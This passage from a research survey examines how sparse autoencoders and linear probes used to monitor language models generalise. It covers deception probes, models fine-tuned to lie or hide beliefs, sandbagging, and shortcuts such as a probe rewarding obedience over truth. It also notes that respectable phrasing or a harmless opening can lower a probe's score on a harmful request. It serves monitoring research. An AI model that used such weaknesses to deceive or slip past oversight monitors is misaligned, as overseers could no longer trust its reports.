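They attribute the transfer to what they call feature drift, meaning that chat training mostly changes when a model uses the concepts it already has and adds few new ones. To test this, they ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same web text and selected the 13–17% of tokens on which the two activations differed most. The SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured some of the change from chat training. Of the latents active in either version, 10–50% were active in both. This fits feature drift, but any large change in an activation is likely to change which latents are active. Comparing these changes with equally large ones from another cause would strengthen the evidence.

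OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is a striking case of transfer. It studies why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after developers fine-tune it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model's activations on pretraining documents. They then applied it to the chat model's conversations before and after the fine-tuning and looked for latents that had become more active.

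From 2.1 million latents, they selected the 1,000 with the largest increases and tested each by adding its direction to the model's activations. They named the most powerful one "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the ordinary behavioural test found any misalignment.

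### How both results can hold

The two sets of results are closer than they first appear. The Pile SAE in Kissane and colleagues' experiment explained 5.4 points less variance on chats than on the Pile, close to the 5 points that Galichin and colleagues measured. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call such a loss small, and that depends on what the SAE is for.

Galichin and colleagues also tried to rebuild a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. A single latent from their web-text SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the direction. The best combination of 64 latents reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. These figures may understate how well the SAE can represent the direction, because the method used only latents that were more active on harmful requests and gave them only positive weights. It would have excluded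 one of the three main latents in the chat SAE from the Qwen experiment, which was more active on harmless requests. Even so, the result fits the finding that an SAE can rebuild chats well on average and still represent refusal badly.

For the persona result, Wang and colleagues needed only at least one latent that tracked and influenced the behaviour, whereas rebuilding a direction from a few latents requires those latents to cover nearly all of it. Toxic characters and sarcastic bad advice are also common in fiction, forums and satire, so an SAE trained on a pretraining corpus is likely to learn them. The end of a harmful request to an AI assistant is much rarer in such a corpus.

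Size probably matters too. OpenAI's SAE had about 64 times as many latents as those in the Qwen experiment and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many. At that size, even a fairly rare concept can have a latent. Kissane and colleagues suggest testing whether wider SAEs trained on pretraining text would find the refusal direction, which would help separate the effect of size from that of the corpus.

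A successful search doesn't show that the dictionary was complete. Wang and colleagues didn't train a second SAE on chats, so their method would have missed any cause of misalignment that had no latent in the first one. They also note that their case was easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and the fine-tuning was brief. They expect that researchers might need other tools after longer fine-tuning.

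### Naming latents from their strongest examples

If the feature drift hypothesis is right, an SAE can accurately reconstruct another model's activations even when its labels are wrong for that model. In the Gemma refusal experiment, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents most associated with harmful requests in the base model and the 64 most associated with them in the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. A label based on what activated a latent in the base model could therefore be wrong for the chat model.

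A person or a language model usually labels a latent by reading the passages that activate it most and proposing a description. In the automated test that McDougall and colleagues used, a language model writes the description and then has to predict which of a new set of passages activate the latent. If those passages come from the same corpus as the first set, a high score shows only that the label works on that corpus.

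In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues called this danger an "interpretability illusion". They studied the language model BERT by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a direction. The top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another dataset could suggest a different theme for the same neuron. They traced the illusion partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible sentences.

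OpenAI's toxic persona latent shows a milder form of the same effect. Wang and colleagues looked for its strongest activations in two public datasets that they had not used to train the SAE. In web text, they found mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, including a conversation between wartime pilots about shooting at mansions. In LMSYS chats, they found jailbreak prompts, the replies to them, and passages that the user had called offensive. An analyst who saw only one of these datasets might have labeled the latent "villains in war stories" or "jailbreaks", depending on which one it was.

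The researchers chose a name that covers both, and they checked it in other ways. On 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, the latent's peak activity distinguished jailbreaks that assign the model a persona from ordinary instructions (AUROC 0.96) and from other kinds of jailbreak (AUROC 0.93). This is much better evidence for the label than a handful of top examples, though an AI judge decided which jailbreaks involved a persona.

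Even within one corpus, the strongest examples may not be typical. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for image models in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. When strong activations are rare, many of the images that activate a feature above a cutoff will be only just above it, so a slightly different cutoff can replace much of the evidence. They propose weighting all images by a factor that grows smoothly with activation. At the highest activation level they tried in a simulation with a known distribution, a small increase in the target activation changed the smooth selection about half as much as the cutoff selection. The mathematics would also apply to text, but their experiments didn't cover it.

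### Choosing a latent on one dataset

Many users of SAEs skip the label and choose a latent by how well it predicts something in a dataset. That dataset becomes another reference distribution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked through public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 to find latents that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They chose latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which some questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and tested those latents on four other datasets.

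The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, but results on other data were uneven. Several did well on equations with missing variables, and a few did well on short passages similar to SQuAD's and on questions about celebrities' ages. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. Linear probes, which use the whole activation, were about 90% accurate on SQuAD, but their accuracy also varied widely on other data, and they did badly on the celebrity questions. The uneven results therefore weren't due only to the use of latents.

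At an earlier layer, the SAE did contain good latents for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but the search using SQuAD had picked out different ones. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single latent elsewhere. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search method can fail even when the SAE contains a suitable latent. So when a latent fails on chats, the cause may be the text used to choose it, even if the SAE was trained on suitable text.

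### What changes when the corpus stays the same

Before attributing a difference between two SAEs to their training text, a researcher needs to know how much they would differ if trained on the same text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

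Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss concepts that another run would find.

A 25% overlap between a web-text SAE and a chat SAE for Llama would therefore be weak evidence that the corpus affects which features an SAE learns. The researcher would also have to train a second SAE on each corpus, as He and colleagues did with their lenses, and show that SAEs from the same corpus overlap more than SAEs from different corpora.

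Differences between seeds could have affected Kissane and colleagues' result, since they had only one SAE per corpus. Their SAEs used the ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose found more consistent across seeds than TopK. But the latents that were active least often were the least likely to reappear with a different seed, and a latent for harmful requests would rarely be active on the Pile. Training with another seed might have produced one. It seems unlikely that chance alone produced a gap of more than 32 to one, but only more training runs could show how much chance contributed.

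Low overlap may exaggerate how much two SAEs disagree. Two perpendicular directions can describe any point in a plane, and so can the same pair rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with its partner, so neither counts as shared, even though both pairs cover the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time under a new seed, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. If real SAEs behave like this, researchers should compare the spaces that groups of latents cover as well as the individual latents.

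The amount of text also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text from the same web corpus. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent to compare each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | Latents shared, BatchTopK design | Latents shared, ReLU design |
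|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 5 million tokens, the SAEs already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual latents would reappear. The overlap might be even lower with a fresh seed, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper lists, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely.

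Ghosh and colleagues also changed which activations the SAE learned from while keeping the source text the same. Random selection preserved the original distribution. Their alternative picked activations far apart from one another, and these vectors were 19–29% longer than average. It gave latents that were easier to label in 79% of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions. Naming the corpus therefore doesn't fully describe the reference distribution, because filtering the activations can change that distribution substantially.

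### Text written by the model

If no outside corpus matches what a model has learned, researchers could train the SAE on text the model generates. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only a beginning-of-text marker and had them generate a corpus, usually of about 100 million tokens. They argue that training an SAE on text outside what the model has learned leads to "fake features", which reflect the dataset rather than the model.

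They first compared this corpus with instruction datasets on Pythia models, which had no chat training. On Pythia 2.8B, two SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13–22% when trained on instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had almost no advantage over two of the three instruction datasets. It usually did slightly worse than ordinary web corpora.

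| Model | The Pile | FineWeb (web pages) | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

Each percentage is the share of latents that two seeds have in common. With only two seeds per corpus, the smaller differences could be noise. The figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Cho and colleagues matched latents using only the decoder weights.

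SAEs trained on the generated text did better on other measures. Classifiers that used their output were most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the SAEs had fewer fake features in five of seven models. The second measure has an unusual reference distribution, random token sequences, and a latent counts as fake if it is active on more than 10% of them. Such a latent might be a meaningless artefact, but it might also detect gibberish, which could help catch jailbreaks that include strings of nonsense.

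Cho and colleagues didn't test chat models. A corpus written entirely by a chat model would also represent only the model's side of a conversation well, because users send typos, pasted documents and attempted jailbreaks that the model might seldom write unprompted.

### What recent public SAEs learn from

In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, the SAEs for base models were trained on text with the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each of them has a counterpart for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made these by training the base-model SAEs further on conversations. They took user prompts from the public datasets LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant and had the Gemma chat models write the replies. Using the Gemma models' own replies avoids a weakness that Kissane and colleagues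 noted in their own experiment, where the replies came from a variety of other models.

Unless they state otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on pretraining text, so the scores may not reflect how well the SAEs work on conversations. For some sets of SAEs, their collection includes extra random seeds at one combination of size and sparsity, so users can measure variation between runs. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which could make SAEs for neighbouring layers look more alike than they otherwise would.

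Other recent projects trained SAEs on very different text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) studied reasoning in Qwen3 models using SAEs trained, with a software library's default settings, on a sample of the pretraining corpus of a different model, SmolLM2. A project in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct entirely on LMSYS chats.

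That project also averaged the SAE's training activations over each turn of the conversation, so every turn counted equally. An ordinary SAE learns from every token, so a 1,000-token reply counts 100 times as much as a 10-token question. In one example, the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In 77% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn. They were worse for picking out a particular turn from a group of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary SAE's latents.

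Much of this research uses LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kissane and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues, and the Anthropic project trained SAEs on the dataset or its prompts. Galichin and colleagues used it for both training and testing, and Wang and colleagues used it to interpret latents. Its conversations date from 2023 or earlier, so they include few of the long sessions with tools and files that are now common for AI agents. An SAE that does well on "chat" in these experiments could therefore lack latents for concepts that matter mainly in agents' work.

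## Labelled examples used to train probes

A probe's developer chooses a property to detect, such as deception, before training, whereas researchers have to find out what a sparse autoencoder's latents mean after it has learned from unlabelled text. The developer collects examples that show the property and examples that don't, and trains a small classifier to tell the model's activations on the two groups apart. Those labelled examples are the probe's reference distribution. If the two groups also differ in length, format or tone, the classifier can use that difference instead of the property.

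### How a linear probe learns

A linear probe converts an activation h into a probability that the property is present:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce the average of this loss, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Each example changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h. A positive example moves w towards its activation, a negative one moves w away, and examples that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently have little effect. If w and b start at zero, p is 0.5 for every example, so with equal numbers of positives and negatives the first step points along the mean-difference vector that researchers use for steering. The labels affect training only through the value of y, so the result is the same whether y marks the intended property or something else that always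 accompanies it.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a harmful subject and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 for a question and 0 for a statement. A developer collects harmful questions, at (1, 3), and harmless statements, at (0, 0). Training produces weights that point along (1, 3). With w = (1, 3) and a threshold of 5, halfway between the two groups, the probe gives these results:

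| Message | In the training data? | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | Yes | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless statement | Yes | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmless question | No | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Harmful statement | No | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

The probe would be 100% accurate on new messages collected in the same way, but wrong about every harmless question and every harmful statement. Ten thousand more harmful questions and harmless statements would not change w. If the developer adds equal numbers of harmless questions and harmful statements, being a question no longer predicts the label, and w turns to point along (1, 0).

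### Wrong direction or wrong threshold

AUROC is the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the table, it is 1 for the two kinds of message in the training data and 0 for the other two, because the harmless question scores 9 and the harmful statement scores 1. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful statement also flags the harmless question. The probe's direction is wrong, and correcting it requires new training data.

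A constant shift in the scores, like the one a different mean caused in the invented monitor, makes only the threshold wrong. Suppose the corrected probe, w = (1, 0), has a threshold of 0.5, and a new system prompt adds 2 to the first coordinate of every activation. Harmless messages now score 2 and harmful ones 3, so the probe flags everything. Its AUROC is still 1, and raising the threshold to 2.5 would fix the problem. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives passed, falls from 1 to 0.5, the value for guessing. A low AUROC therefore suggests that the direction is wrong, but if only balanced accuracy is low, the problem is probably the threshold.

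### Truth probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes were trained on simple statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one of these probes, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, for Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on six topics and tested it on a seventh, scientific facts, where its accuracy was 81–83% depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to 37–41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

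About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score well below that suggests that the probe had learned something whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". It may have learned whether the subject and the rest of the sentence usually go together, as "the earth" and "orbits the sun" do. This matches truth in affirmative statements but falsehood in negated ones.

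Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. When they swapped the roles of the two topics, accuracy on negated company statements reached 57–63%. The probe generalized poorly from negations on one topic to negations on the other.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the general conclusion, hypothesizing that transfer to negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts transfer as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5, a low bar for a lie detector.

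### Apollo's deception probes

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception rather than to tell true statements from false ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe and repeat the method in *Did you lie?*. Each training example is the beginning of a simple factual statement, placed after a system prompt that asks the model either to be honest or to deceive. The probe learns from the last five tokens of each unfinished statement. Both groups use the same statements, so the probe can't separate them by the statements' topic or wording. But because the instructions differ, the label reflects what the model was told to do as much as what it is doing.

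The probe scores a reply by averaging its scores over the reply's tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which used the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled together instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' averages. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on the role-playing test.

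The two percentiles differ because pooling gives long replies more weight. If 95 replies of 500 tokens all score 1 and five replies of 10 tokens all score 3, the short replies supply about 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled 99th percentile is 1. A threshold just above 1 would flag 5% of the replies. Raising it to at least 3 would keep false alarms to 1% without changing the probe's direction, but the probe would catch fewer lies.

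Cooney and colleagues then tested probes on two broader sets of lies. For the first, they used 64 different prompts to tell models to lie about trivia, and another 64 to tell them to be honest. For the second, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One kind of model acts on a belief that the user is female, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They trained each probe from scratch on each model, so an outdated probe can't explain the results. The table gives medians for the Apollo probe and for their own "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that follow-up question.

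| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Apollo | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes ranked the trained models' replies equally well, but the Apollo probe's accuracy was close to guessing. If the scores of lies and honest replies followed normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "did you lie?" probe came close to that. The Apollo probe seems to have had both a direction that separated these lies less well and a threshold from Alpaca that didn't suit them. The comparison is rough because the figures are medians over several models.

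Cooney and colleagues also produced the hidden belief about gender with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The Apollo probe still did badly, so it was poor at detecting this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened its direction.

### When the test labels are doubtful

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of prompted and trained lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that Apollo's kind of probe and a method based on follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how much a new threshold would have improved these results.

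Some of the labels may also be wrong. One setting asks hazardous-knowledge questions under a harmful framing and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless framings. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's replies, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on lies and 13% of those on honest replies. If the checking model was right, even a perfect lie detector would score badly on this test.

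*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench to test two kinds of generalisation separately. It puts all the replies about a given statement in either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't succeed by recognising statements from its training set. It then scores the same probe on types of lie that were absent from training, which is a harder test.

A collection of lies also leaves out deception without false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Training labels based on truth would mark those replies as honest.

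### One model, nine training sets

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published probes with one of their own on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. All nine are linear, and the biggest difference between them is the training data.

For the main test, the researchers gave models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and asked each persona about 100 questions. They first compared the personas' false answers with true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. In that comparison, a probe can succeed by detecting the system prompt. They then placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished true answers from false ones.

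Another test separates truth from obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for seven of the probes, and a higher score means the probe is better at recognising the true answer.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
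|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat template | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
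| The same kind of statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column shows the question-and-statement problem in real probes. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe scored the obedient wrong answer higher in about 97% of comparisons. Chat models usually tell the truth and follow instructions together, and the published training sets did little to separate the two.

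Von Klinski and colleagues separated them by adding yes/no questions with an instruction to always answer wrongly. They included both answers to each question and labelled them by correctness, so the true answer was the disobedient one. Their probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with that test in mind. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contains no personas, although a model told to play a flat-earther also disobeys when it answers truthfully. Across Llama and two Gemma models, their probe scored at least 0.900 on every persona test.

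Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the researchers' three tests for specific shortcuts, including obedience, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

Two rows of the table bear on whether a tool built on ordinary text works in chat. The plain-text and chat-template probes were trained on the same facts, but on the personas the plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the chat-template probe had 0.899. The template may not explain the whole difference, because the plain-text probe read the last token of the statement, while the chat-template probe read the marker that ends the assistant's turn.

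Whether a flat-earther persona lies at all is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because the user is equally misinformed whatever the cause. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs would fail their test but might still be useful for another purpose.

### High-stakes conversations

A developer who has no labelled conversations can ask another model to write some. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* to train probes that find conversations in which a model's reply could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical treatment or investments. They first asked GPT-4o directly for examples, but a few words in the text revealed the label. Next, they had GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages for each one in varied tones,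 lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous examples and those dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial", which let a simple word-counting classifier guess the label.

They trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B. They settled on an attention probe, which gives each token a score for how high the stakes seem and a weight for how much the token should count, then takes the weighted average of the scores. They tested on six existing datasets, including user chats, tool-use sessions, medical notes and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. Even so, the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, since GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data.

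The AUROC averaged above 0.91 across the test sets, comparable to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using about a millionth of the compute. The results were weaker when few false alarms were allowed. With 1% of low-stakes cases flagged, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe shouldn't act alone where false alarms affect users, but could select conversations for a model that uses more compute to check.

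To measure how much the synthetic data had missed, they continued training the probe on examples from the test domains. Four of the six datasets had separate examples for this. As few as 32 of them, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, significantly raised the average AUROC, and with more the probe outperformed the best prompted monitor, Llama 3.3 70B itself. Moving a threshold cannot change an AUROC, so the extra examples must have improved how the probe ranked conversations. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained first on the synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

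A developer may have far fewer than 16 real examples of the behaviour a probe should detect. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this situation in spam and honesty detection. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on an equally small number of negatives. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

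### Trigger words and familiar scenes

The word filter hadn't removed every shortcut. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult messages by hand and found that their probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message without the word "emergency". The probe could also miss harmful requests phrased in respectable language, such as a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". A request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people scored lower because of its harmless beginning. These selected cases don't give an error rate, but they show how someone could word a malicious request to avoid detection.

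A probe can learn to recognise the setting of a conversation instead of the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested whether activations could predict a model's misbehaviour before it acted. The activations predicted the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), while the best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801. That probe's accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. For five of six pairs of subject areas, a probe trained on one gave no benefit on the other. If misbehaviour is more common in one area than another, a probe tested on data from both can seem to predict misbehaviour when it only recognises the area.

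### A probe for binding errors

Some probes have kept working on unfamiliar data. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied a simple mistake. A prompt assigns a task to each of eight entities, adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asks for the task of one entity. Models often name the wrong task even though a linear probe can recover the right one from the activation at the end of the question. Ravulapalli and colleagues use disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error:

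score = probe's confidence if the two agree, and minus the probe's confidence if they disagree

Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.079. The probes for six models were then frozen and tested on prompts with new vocabulary, new distracting prose or a new amount of distraction. The advantage stayed positive for every model under every change, averaging 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models on familiar prompts. When two changes were made at once, it remained positive for five of the six models but fell to −0.081 and −0.149 for OLMoE-1B-7B, which had also started with the smallest advantage.

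The training data helps explain this. The researchers paired entities and tasks at random in every prompt, so a probe could learn nothing from an entity's identity. They also checked that the probe wasn't just outputting any task in the prompt, or the last one. When they kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each entity in turn, the probe's output changed to match the entity in question for 15 of the 16 models.

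The task is artificial and its answers are single tokens, which made this control possible but makes it hard to say how well the method would work on conversations. The published advantage is also the difference in performance between the probe and the model's confidence, so it could stay the same even if both became less reliable.

### Probes that measure angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, changed the description of the activation instead of the labels. They chose a few hundred fixed inputs, called anchors, from the training data and described each new activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

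coordinate j = arccos(h·aⱼ ÷ (length of h × length of aⱼ))

With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an activation at (3, 3) becomes (45°, 45°). If a second model stored the same information with its axes rotated, its anchors would rotate too and the angles would stay the same. A probe trained on angles can therefore work on another model. Bakker and Louizos found that it can also help when the data changes.

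The clearest success was predicting, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether the final answer to a maths problem would be correct. The probes were trained on MATH, a set of maths problems, and tested without retraining on another set, GSM8K. The safety task used replies that Llama Guard, a content classifier, had labelled as safe or unsafe. The table shows AUROCs multiplied by 100 for probes used on the same model that supplied their training data.

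| Task | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, same dataset | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| Maths, from MATH to GSM8K | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| Safety, same dataset (average of two) | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Safety, from one dataset to the other (average of both directions) | 78.3 | 77.9 |

When the dataset changed, the anchored probe lost 6.5 points on maths and the standard probe lost 14.9. On safety, both lost 13 or 14 points. The smaller drop on maths may not be due entirely to the anchors, because the anchored probe used activations from all layers and the standard probe used only one layer.

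The anchors are themselves a reference distribution, drawn from the original dataset. Of the two safety datasets, BeaverTails contains curated prompts and Toxic-chat contains real user conversations. Toxic-chat conversations were further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than other BeaverTails prompts were. When both the model and the dataset changed, transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat reached only 65.1, compared with 79.6 in the opposite direction. Bakker and Louizos suggest that transfer depends on how well the anchors cover the new data. Their evidence is a correlation, but it is consistent with the familiar problem of a reference that lacks the relevant cases.

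### What separates the successes from the failures

One possible explanation is that many training sets contain text the monitored model didn't write. The model's activations while reading someone else's lie may differ from those while telling its own. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compared such text, as training data, with responses the model gave naturally, under an incentive or on instruction. Probes for behaviours that are evident in the text generalised well, but those for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were much less reliable when the subject area changed.

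Whether models wrote the training examples themselves can't fully explain how well a detector generalises. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models had written themselves, in 12 settings, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise them. These detectors were whole models rather than linear probes, so they had far more capacity to learn a general idea of lying. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70–0.75 on others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, trained their probe entirely on prepared statements and answers, and it did well on replies that the models wrote. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, a study of reasoning models, also found that text made from templates was nearly as good for training as the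 models' own responses.

More varied training examples don't reliably help either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on a broader collection of deceptive examples, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied between models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that combining several types of lie in training didn't improve detection of new ones. Adding datasets doesn't remove a shortcut if the liar has a different system prompt from the honest speaker in all of them.

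The training data for both the binding-error probe and von Klinski and colleagues' probe breaks the link between the label and an obvious alternative that the probe could learn instead, so this shortcut no longer lowers the loss. This is the best-supported explanation, because the comparison of the nine training sets held the model and the type of probe fixed. The method's weakness is that a developer has to think of the shortcut beforehand.

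Balancing the examples in this way doesn't explain every success, since Bakker and Louizos didn't do it with their maths problems. In their case, the new task closely resembled the old one. Resemblance also explains the one striking transfer that Hopkins and colleagues found between types of lie. That transfer was from models that denied being able to make pictures out of text characters to models that played chess badly on purpose, and both involve a pretended inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, even though both involve saying something false.

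## Alarm thresholds and the shift to deployed traffic

Even a probe trained on good data can overwhelm its operators with false alarms, or miss attacks, if its threshold was set on traffic that differs from deployed traffic.

### A threshold as a percentile

Operators usually set the alarm threshold according to the false positive rate they can tolerate. For a rate of 1%, they run the monitor on a sample of conversations presumed harmless and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. This method requires no examples of attacks.

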